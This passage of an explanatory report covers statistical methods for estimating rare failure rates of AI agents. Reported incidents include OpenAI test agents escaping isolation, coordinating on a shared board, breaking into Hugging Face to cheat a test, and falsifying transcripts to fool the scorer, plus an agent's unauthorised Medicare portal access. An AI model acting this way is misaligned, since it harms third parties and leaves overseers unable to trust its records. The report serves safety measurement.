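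The best-known application is to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND started from the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

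An AI agent can build up a record much faster than a car can, because an operator can run thousands of copies at once. This makes it practical to test modest targets, such as the harm ceiling of 0.5 per 100,000 tasks, but it helps little with the most extreme targets. Copies running at once are also less independent than separate cars on separate roads.

### Prior evidence and structured arguments

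These results limit what testing alone can show, but operators usually have some prior knowledge. Suppose the coding agent's operator has removed its permission to delete production data and is 90% sure that this makes the failure impossible. Bayesian statistics combines this prior belief with the test record, but the operator must also estimate how often the failure would occur if it were still possible.

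Conservative Bayesian methods fill such gaps with the least favourable assumption. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. In this example, the least favourable assumption is that the remaining 10% of the probability falls on a rate just above the operator's limit, b. A rate that breaks the limit by so little is the hardest to detect. After n clean tasks, the probability that the agent meets the limit is then at least

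0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−n × b))

For a limit of 0.5 per 100,000, about 150,000 clean tasks raise this probability from 90% to 95%. The rule of three requires 600,000 for its 95% bound, although the two percentages don't mean quite the same thing. An operator who was only 50% sure at the start would need about 590,000 clean tasks to reach 95%. The test is therefore smaller almost entirely because of the prior belief, and a customer who doesn't share that belief has no reason to accept it.

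Even with strong prior evidence, a small test adds almost no confidence that a system meets an extreme target. Under the same conservative method, an engineer who is 90% sure that a system meets aviation's target, and who then observes 1,000 hours without a failure, can be only 90.000009% sure.

In aviation and nuclear power, much of the evidence for safety comes from the design process. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how these industries use safety cases, the structured arguments that OpenAI hopes to adopt. Engineers identify hazards early, change the design to reduce them, and keep the argument up to date until they retire the system. Many such decisions make an aircraft engine safe to use, and tests in which it doesn't fail are only part of the evidence.

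Feakins and colleagues argue that many proposed safety cases for AI start too late. The developer finishes a model, looks for dangerous behaviour, finds none and argues that the model is safe to deploy. In their view, no other safety-critical industry would accept that reasoning. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that justifies a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a similar concern and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

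A safety case for the coding agent could claim that no single error can permanently destroy customer data. The argument might be that the agent has no permission to delete production data, that a separate system keeps backups the agent can't reach, and that staff can restore the data from them within a day. The operator can test each claim directly, without waiting for 15 million tasks without a failure.

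But a safety case depends on its premises being true. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were designed to let agents install software packages without reaching the open internet. In July 2026, agents got around this restriction by exploiting a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the supplier of the package service had known about, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A safety case that relied on the agents being isolated would have had a false premise, and earlier runs in which no agent escaped would have misleadingly appeared to support it.

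### A new model starts a new record

The rule of three assumes one failure rate for the whole record, but a new model can have a different rate. Williams and colleagues report extremist content in 0.1 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies with GPT-5, 2.0 with GPT-5.1, 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5's nearly clean record was therefore a poor predictor of later models' rates.

Frequent releases limit how low the bound can go. Suppose a new version of the coding agent arrives every three weeks, after about 700,000 tasks. Even if people checked every task perfectly and found no critical failures, the bound for that version would be 3 ÷ 700,000, or about 0.4 per 100,000. The operator would replace the version before it had run enough tasks to show a rate as low as one in 5,000,000.

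Combining the records of several versions gives a lower bound only if the versions have the same failure rate. That assumption may be reasonable if an unchanged control prevents the failure, such as the agent having no permission to delete data. It is much less reasonable if safety depends on the model's judgement. The type of work also matters. For example, OpenAI's evaluations for shorter tasks missed the misbehaviour of its long-running model.

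### One failure or 700?

The same incident in July also shows why independence matters. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, the agents tried to do well on the test by reaching the internet and breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour.

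*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. It is unclear whether an indicator should count this as one failure or 700.

Suppose OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, an invented figure within that range. Counting each participant as a failure gives a rate of 2.3%, while counting the whole attack as one failure gives about 3 per 100,000. Neither rate is a good forecast for another agent, because an agent's risk depended mostly on whether it had found the others. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it.

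To estimate harm, it is more natural to count one attack on one company and record its severity separately. The 700 participants are important evidence of how agents influence one another, but they provide only one example for estimating how often such a group will form. Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of a larger joint effort to cheat on the test, which is another reason not to treat the participants as 700 separate decisions. An operator should publish both numbers and use the number of groups to calculate uncertainty.

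A clean record is also weaker evidence when the test runs depend on one another. If 2,000 runs share one environment, all of them may pass because no agent has yet found a flaw in it. Once one agent finds the flaw and tells the others, hundreds can fail within days. The 2,000 passes are therefore closer to one trial of the environment than to 2,000 independent trials. For a single trial, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, so a pass rules out only rates above that.

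The investigators also found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. All the observed falsification was small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. Still, a clean record is less convincing if the agents can alter it.

These events don't provide a failure rate for OpenAI's products, because the models ran without OpenAI's production safeguards and much of the activity came from an internal research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, but an operator would still have to test them on agents that cooperate with one another.

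### Failures that come to light late

A record can also look clean because nobody has found the failure yet. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than public models was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), the portal held aggregated data rather than individual medical histories. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

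According to documents that the government later gave to parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The team was looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later. Staff there noticed the email the following day and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September.

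The table shows this case alongside the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Dates for the Medicare case are in Australian time.

| Event in 2026 | When it occurred | When someone found it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | May | Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team |
| Agents take control of an internal OpenAI service | From 26 June | Suspicious activity on 27 June, the takeover on 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring tools and incident staff |
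| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face's security team |
| The same attack, traced to OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | OpenAI |
| An agent accesses the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a review of past runs |
| The same access, as known to the portal's owner | 19 June | 11 September | Services Australia, from OpenAI's email |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as responsible five days later. For a few days, therefore, the victim knew about the failure, but it was missing from the agent operator's record. An operator who relies entirely on internal monitoring will miss such reports, so the indicator needs to include failures that outsiders find.

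OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. An indicator that counted unauthorised internet access would have risen in May, while one that counted only known attacks on other companies would have stayed at zero through all these warnings.

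A report of no failures also depends on how far the investigation has got. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement on the attack to say that its review to date had found no other activity as severe or as large. The agent had entered the Medicare portal more than five weeks earlier. The update may still be correct, because that breach was smaller, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that nothing else serious had happened.

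Long delays seem to be common. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, compiled 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. The median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Some of that time passed after the companies had discovered the incidents. The list can't include incidents that are still secret, so the typical delay may be longer. Only 12% of the disclosures identified the exact model and version, so outsiders often can't tell which system's record a failure belongs to.

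An operator can account for late discovery with a recall estimate that starts low and rises over time. Suppose the coding agent has a kind of critical failure that its graders and monitors can't see, and that half of the undiscovered cases are found every 60 days. At the end of a month, the operator would know of only about 15% of that month's cases. If none had been found among 1,000,000 tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.9 per 100,000, compared with 0.3 if discovery were immediate. After another 60 days without a discovery, the bound would fall to about 0.5.

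The operator therefore has to update the bound for each month as time passes, even if the count of known failures remains zero. A month that has just ended without a known failure is weaker evidence than one that still has none six months later. If some failures are never discovered, the bound stays too low however long the operator waits.

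## Can rare failures be estimated without waiting for them?

An operator who relies only on failure-free records may need years to show that a failure is very rare. The operator can get an estimate sooner by labeling a larger share of suspicious trajectories than of the rest, extrapolating from the riskiest tasks in a test, or altering the model so that it fails more often and then correcting for the alteration. All of these methods can give badly wrong estimates when failures occur somewhere the operator rarely samples.

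### Sampling production unevenly

Suppose, with invented figures, that the coding agent produces 10 million trajectories and a monitor flags 10,000 of them. If 1,000 trajectories contain a failure, a plain random sample of 7,000 would include fewer than one on average. Survey statisticians would instead divide the traffic into groups, or strata, label a random sample from each, and scale up the results:

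estimated failures = sum over all strata of (trajectories in the stratum × failures found ÷ trajectories labelled)

The operator has people label 2,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged trajectories.

| Stratum | Trajectories | Labelled | Failures found | Estimated failures | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 880 to 1,120 |
| Unflagged | 9,990,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 6,000 |

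Nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate, which comes entirely from flagged traffic, is about how many failures remain in the unflagged traffic. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 5,000 labeled unflagged trajectories is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06%, or about 6,000 failures among 9,990,000 trajectories. The true total could therefore be anywhere from about 900 to 7,000, and the monitor's recall could be from 14% to 100%.

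Each flagged label represents 5 trajectories, while each unflagged label represents about 2,000. One failure among the 5,000 unflagged labels would have raised the estimate from 1,000 to about 3,000.

The operator could label the other 8,000 flagged trajectories and get an exact count for that stratum, but the unflagged traffic could still contain up to 6,000 failures. If the operator instead labelled 8,000 more unflagged trajectories and again found no failures, that limit would fall to about 2,300. The standard Neyman allocation divides labels in proportion to each stratum's size times the standard deviation of its labels. Even if the unflagged traffic contained only 100 failures, it would assign about 90% of the labels to that traffic. Labelling mostly flagged trajectories therefore gives a poor estimate of the total number of failures, although it is a good way to find failures to fix.

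Dividing the traffic more finely doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the operator spends 3,000 of the 5,000 unflagged labels on the 100,000 trajectories that came closest to being flagged. This may reveal failures just below the monitor's cut-off, but it leaves only 2,000 labels for the remaining 9,890,000 trajectories, which could contain almost 15,000 undetected failures. Uneven sampling gives a precise estimate of the total only if nearly all failures fall in the heavily sampled strata, and confirming that from the sample would take many more labels.

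### Extrapolating from the riskiest tasks

A label records whether a trajectory failed, but not how close it came. One successful task may have had a 1 in 50 chance of failing and another a chance of one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it into a score, using natural logarithms:

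score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. It is −1.93 when p is 0.1% and −0.21 when p is 29%.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score s is close to a straight line:

log(share of queries above s) = a × s + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set the share to 1 ÷ n and solve for the score:

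forecast score = −(log n + b) ÷ a

(Their printed equation has a minus sign before b, which is a slip.)

Suppose a test of the coding agent gives the invented values a = −4 and b = −14.64. For 1,000 tasks, log n is 6.91 and the forecast score is −1.93, so the riskiest task has a 0.1% chance of failing. For a million tasks, log n is 13.82 and the score is −0.21, so the riskiest task has about a 29% chance of failing.

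| Number of tasks | Forecast failure probability of the riskiest task |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 100,000 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 29% |

The forecast is sensitive to the slope. A line through the same first point with a slope of −3 instead of −4 would give 50% for a million tasks, and a slope of −5 would give 18%.

The 29% applies to one task and isn't the agent's failure rate. Under the invented line, the thousand riskiest of a million tasks would together produce about nine failures if each ran once, and the riskiest would contribute only 0.29 of them. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure across all queries:

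aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single query is very risky, because small risks add up over many queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 requests and used it to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training, all from 2024.

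On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000.

A typical error of that size would make the method useless for checking a release threshold. But most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one exact sentence, which can be extremely small. A smaller experiment was closer to what an operator would do. The researchers sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5.

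They also tested whether the method could forecast misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different standing instructions. The forecast for the most harmful instruction was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the test has pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%. On those questions, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

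The direction of the errors was reassuring, because the forecasts for dangerous requests were too low only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain why. They divide the forecast error into several parts:

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − missing-group term + remainder

The rank term comes from fitting a line to a few top scores. On average, it makes the forecast too high for nearly all practical test and deployment sizes, including when the deployment is 100 times larger than the test. The curvature term depends on how far the true tail departs from a straight line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The missing-group term arises when a rare, high-risk group of tasks occurs in deployment but not in the test, and it makes the forecast too low.

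For example, suppose one task in 10,000 gives the coding agent access to a production password, and the agent fails on half of those tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of including none of them. The operator would then fit the line to the other tasks and expect about nine failures in a million from the riskiest thousand. But a million tasks would include about 100 with the password, adding about 50 failures. The operator could not detect this from the test scores. As with the unflagged traffic, the estimate would miss these failures, but here the formula appears to account for them.

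Schwarzer and Niekum also examined real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection, using four measures, including toxicity and reply length. The shape of the tail varied greatly with the measure and the sample size, so no single correction will work everywhere. They propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast, which reduced forecast errors in two small demonstrations. The simplest version of this training often made a model more predictable by making it riskier, so they blocked updates that would raise a task's risk.

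### Risky tasks and unlucky runs

An agent's failure rate in production averages over variation in both the tasks users bring and what the agent does on each one. Suppose two agents each fail on one task in 10,000. Agent A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any task. Agent B always fails on one kind of task, which makes up 1 in 10,000 tasks, and never fails on the others. Running 100 ordinary tasks thousands of times each would reveal Agent A's failure rate, but would almost certainly find no failures by Agent B. Running many different tasks once each would not distinguish the two agents.

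The distinction also affects the remedy, because the operator of Agent B can look for the dangerous kind of task and block it, but Agent A has no such kind of task.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study models that behave like Agent B. Their models always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so only the input varies. They estimate how often a random input leads to a given token, at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for such inputs often found none and estimated zero. A method that worked on the model's internal activations avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. That method scored best when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, while their own method often did best when they penalised both kinds of error about equally. An operator choosing an estimator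 therefore has to decide which error is worse, as when setting a threshold for blocking actions. The experiments used very small models with one to four layers.

In real use, whether a model fails depends on both the prompt the user happens to write and the answer the model happens to sample. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise failure rate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the rate when another user words the same request differently.

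Pernice and Aranguri argue in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) that the straight line Jones and colleagues found in extreme-value forecasting may reflect how the prompts in a collection vary rather than how a model's answers vary in a given situation.

Extreme-value forecasting also takes a lot of compute when an operator has to rerun each task to estimate p, because measuring a probability near 0.1% takes thousands of runs. At 10,000 runs for each of 1,000 tasks, the operator would need 10 million runs of the coding agent, as many as its users generate in ten months. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this number by stopping early on tasks that look unlikely to be among the riskiest, or by estimating p with importance sampling.

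### Making failures frequent and correcting for it

With importance sampling, researchers draw answers from an altered model that fails often, and then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to produce it. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y, and let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is the total probability of all failures:

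failure rate = sum over all answers of P(y) × h(y)

Let Q(y) be the probability of the same answer under the altered model. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) changes nothing, provided that Q(y) is above zero for every failure the original model could produce:

failure rate = sum over all answers of Q(y) × [P(y) ÷ Q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is the average of P(y) ÷ Q(y) × h(y) over answers from the altered model. Researchers can therefore draw N answers from that model and calculate

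estimate = (1 ÷ N) × sum of P(y) ÷ Q(y) over the failures found

They can compute both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

Suppose the original model writes a destructive command in 1 of 10,000 answers and the altered model writes the same command in 1 of 5 (both figures are invented). Each failure from the altered model then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005. If 100 of 500 answers from the altered model fail, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. The standard error is about 9% of that rate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers for the same precision, or 2,500 times as many.

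Real savings are usually much smaller because failures take many forms. Suppose instead that the original model can destroy data with either of two commands, each with a probability of 0.00005. The altered model writes the first command in 20% of answers but the second in only 0.001%. In 99.5% of 500-answer batches, the second command never appears, and the estimate is close to 0.00005, half the true rate. In the other 0.5%, it usually appears once with a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 0.01, a hundred times the true rate. These errors cancel out over many batches, but an operator who runs only one will probably get an estimate that looks stable but is too low.

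Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

(standard error ÷ failure rate)² = (1 ÷ N) × [(1 − r) ÷ r + D ÷ r]

Here r is the share of the altered model's answers that fail. D measures how unevenly the altered model increases the different forms of failure, and is zero if all increase by the same factor. With one command, r is 0.2 and D is 0, which gives the 9% error. With two commands, D is about 5,000 and the error rises to about 700% of the rate. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage, and it is hard to detect because the batch usually lacks the failures that would reveal it.

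Importance sampling doesn't remove the grader's false alarms either. In the example with one command, a harmless answer has a weight of about 1.25, while a real failure has a weight of 0.0005. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in the batch, that error adds 1.25 ÷ 500 = 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate. People would have to check the 100 or so flagged answers, but that is far less work than checking the flags from a million ordinary answers.

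### How the 2026 methods create and count failures

Angell and colleagues alter a model by activation steering. They compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference to its activations as it generates text. To keep the altered model close to the original, they can mix the two models' predictions or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries.

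The researchers tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. With steering, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the rates from plain sampling, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Steering also reduced the number of samples needed to measure flattery and invented facts in two of the models.

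The comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples. For those requests, the method sometimes estimates tiny probabilities, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which 10,000 samples are far too few to check.

The method also needs examples of unsafe answers, which may be hard to collect if the failure is rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with iterative unalignment, which retrains the model's weights to make the failure more common. Because almost no early answers contain the failure, they train on a surrogate, a related quantity they can compute for every answer. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate might be the probability of writing the delete command. A second training term limits how far the new model drifts from the original, and the researchers adjust its strength as the weights become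 more or less stable.

The researchers estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. After training, it needed only 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, but the error range containing 95% of runs still averaged a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to settle whether an agent meets a limit. The researchers also chose events whose true probabilities they could verify. Dangerous behaviour is harder to define and check, and if the surrogate leaves out one way of failing, the training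 may never uncover it.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that compares a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then reverses the change and continues in the same direction until failures become common. It builds on work by Pernice and Aranguri, who measured failures at several points between a model and a less safe version and extended the trend to the original model. They needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling, but only to sort prompts into those that ever produced a harmful answer in 100,000 runs and those that never did, so the result doesn't show that the estimated rates were equally accurate.

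ALE first scans unlabelled answers to choose how far to push the model. It then labels a single batch of about 1,000 answers, and calculates from the token probabilities of the failures how quickly the failure rate changes. If the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line,

target rate = measured rate × e^(−slope × distance)

In one of the researchers' batches, 5.5 steps from the safety-trained model, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed. With an invented slope of 1.8, the safety-trained model's own failure rate would be 0.12 × e^(−1.8 × 5.5), or about 0.6 per 100,000. A slope 10% steeper would lower that estimate by a factor of 2.7.

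Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on insecure code written by versions of Qwen3-8B. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counting, which were as low as a few in 100,000. ALE calculates both an extrapolated estimate and an ordinary importance-sampling estimate from the same batch, so the two methods can be compared on the exceptions. In one task, the altered model produced none of the insecure programs that the real model had written, and importance sampling gave a rate about 77 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. In another, importance sampling was 11 times too high because of one heavily weighted failure. Both errors are expected from the example with two commands. Extrapolation also had large errors, with one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high.

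*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare failures without changing the model. The method pauses the model several times while it writes a batch of answers, groups similar unfinished answers, and continues about the same number of answers from each group. Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers look risky. The method replaces those 2 with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.02 ÷ 50 = 0.0004, and keeps 50 of the other 98, each with a weight of 0.98 ÷ 50 = 0.0196. If 5 of the risky copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

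The estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping wastes samples. On one prompt for toxic stories, with a failure rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, grouping by the model's internal activations made sampling at most 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by a toxicity score alone, or at random, made it less efficient. Even with the best grouping, the estimates varied between repeats by more than the failure rate itself. The method did better on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but failures there were not very rare, with rates between 0.25% and 4%. Its average errors in three categories were 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the steering method.

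| Method | What it needs | Models and failures tested | Saving over plain sampling | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Internal activations and examples of unsafe answers | Five open models; harmful answers, flattery, invented facts | 10 to 20 times | The steered model rarely produces some forms of the failure |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Access to retrain the model and a surrogate for the failure | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2; events with known probabilities | Over 800 times for certain events rarer than 1 in 10 million | The surrogate ignores some forms of the failure |
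| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from before and after safety training | Qwen3-8B; insecure code | About 1,000 labels plus an unlabelled scan, where counting can take hundreds of thousands of runs | The logarithm of the rate doesn't follow a straight line |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | A score for answers and, for good results, internal activations | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B; toxic stories and harmful answers | About 2 times at best on the toxic-story prompt above | The grouping doesn't separate risky answers from safe ones |

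The savings aren't directly comparable. Plain sampling needs more samples as failures become rarer, so a method tested on one-in-a-billion events has more room to save than one tested on one-in-10,000 events. Each team also chose its own tasks. Reichherzer and colleagues, for example, found that importance sampling with a carefully chosen altered model was more accurate than ALE on short pieces of code, though it needed about four times as many labels.

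Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, instead repeatedly cut an answer at some point, have the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the change in a way that favours unusual answers. They used this method to find hard-to-read stories from an 8-million-parameter model, so its value for safety failures is still unproven. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it found none of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

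### What still stands between these methods and agents

All of these methods require someone to define the failure in advance. A surrogate for deleting data won't reveal an agent that lies in its final report, and a forecast for one dangerous behaviour doesn't cover another. People who label production traffic may notice a new kind of failure, but they can count it only after they have defined it and reread the earlier trajectories.

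Changing the definition of a failure later can also make old samples unusable. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure and reused their earlier samples. The estimates based on grouping answers by internal activations were off by 1% to 2%, while the steering method's estimate was off by 58%. Steering had produced mainly the most toxic stories and too few of the milder ones that the lower threshold now counted. An operator who expects to revise a severity scale has a reason to prefer methods that sample from the original model.

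If the coding agent's operator rents its model from another company, it may be unable to steer or retrain the model or see all its token probabilities. The model's developer would have to apply any method that requires this access. The operator can still sample its traffic unevenly and rerun tasks to make extreme-value forecasts.

None of these papers estimates a failure rate for a language-model agent that works through many steps with real tools. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason first. For longer conversations, they give a formula that multiplies the weights from successive turns, but they leave testing it to future work. Pernice and Aranguri also say their approach extends to multi-turn tests, but they don't try it. Schwarzer and Niekum include an agent that takes many steps, but that agent moves around a small grid, avoiding dangerous squares.

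Long trajectories are difficult because small differences between the altered and original models accumulate. If the altered model made each token of a failure 1% more likely, the failure's weight would shrink by a factor of about 7 over 200 tokens and about 10⁸⁶ over 20,000 tokens. Real differences partly cancel out, but even a modest imbalance could leave a few trajectories with nearly all the weight. Returning to the original model after the first few tokens, as Angell and colleagues sometimes do, stops the differences from accumulating further. For an agent, the operator would also have to know which step to alter, and the decisive step may come hours into the task.

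Schwarzer and Niekum note that importance sampling also requires many failures during testing, which may be unacceptable when each one has real consequences. An operator can't run a deliberately unsafe coding agent on customers' databases, so the altered agent would have to run in a simulated environment, which raises the same doubts about realism as OpenAI's replays of coding work.

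## How can the indicator improve while safety does not?

The methods so far assume that the failure rate stays fixed while the operator measures it. Once a release depends on the rate, the agent's developers benefit from a lower number, and training can push the agent towards behaviour that scores well without being safer.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. A later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes the goal, which a decision-maker cares about but can't observe directly, from the proxy that stands in for it. A Goodhart effect occurs when pressure to improve the proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the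 goal. For the invented coding agent, the goal is few real failures, and the proxy is usually the measured failure rate. The relationship can break in four ways.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law comes from measurement error. Every measured rate is the true rate plus some error, so an operator who picks the release with the lowest measured rate selects partly for safety and partly for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

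In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the goal within the observed range but not far outside it. Suppose versions of the coding agent that ask five questions per task commit fewer unauthorised actions than versions that ask one. If an operator extrapolates from this and has the agent ask fifty, developers will approve most of them unread, and unauthorised actions may rise again.

The causal form arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Past versions of an agent with few blocked attempts may have been safer because a well-behaved agent rarely tries anything forbidden. If the operator loosens the permission checks, blocked attempts also fall, but only because more forbidden attempts succeed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from training, where a reward model scores answers in place of a human judge. Informative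 answers tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

The adversarial form involves another party with its own goals. A product team whose bonus depends on the rate of serious failures has a reason to argue that doubtful cases are minor. This is close to Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator influences decisions, the more people will corrupt it. A model could also manipulate its own score. According to the 2022 study of reward models, the models it tested were probably not capable enough to do this, but later ones might be.

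### Choosing the best of five

Regressional error is the easiest of the four to calculate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator has five candidate releases, each with a true rate of 20 serious failures per 100,000 tasks, and measures each one on 100,000 trajectories. The counts will vary around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. On average, the lowest of five values from a normal distribution is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean:

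20 − 1.16 × 4.5 ≈ 15

The chosen release therefore looks about a quarter safer than it is. Choosing it does no harm, since the other four were equally unsafe, but treating 15 as its true rate might. If the operator's limit were 15 per 100,000, a single candidate would have a 16% chance of passing, while the chance that at least one of the five passes would be 57%. The expected lowest count falls to about 13 with ten candidates and about 12 with 27.

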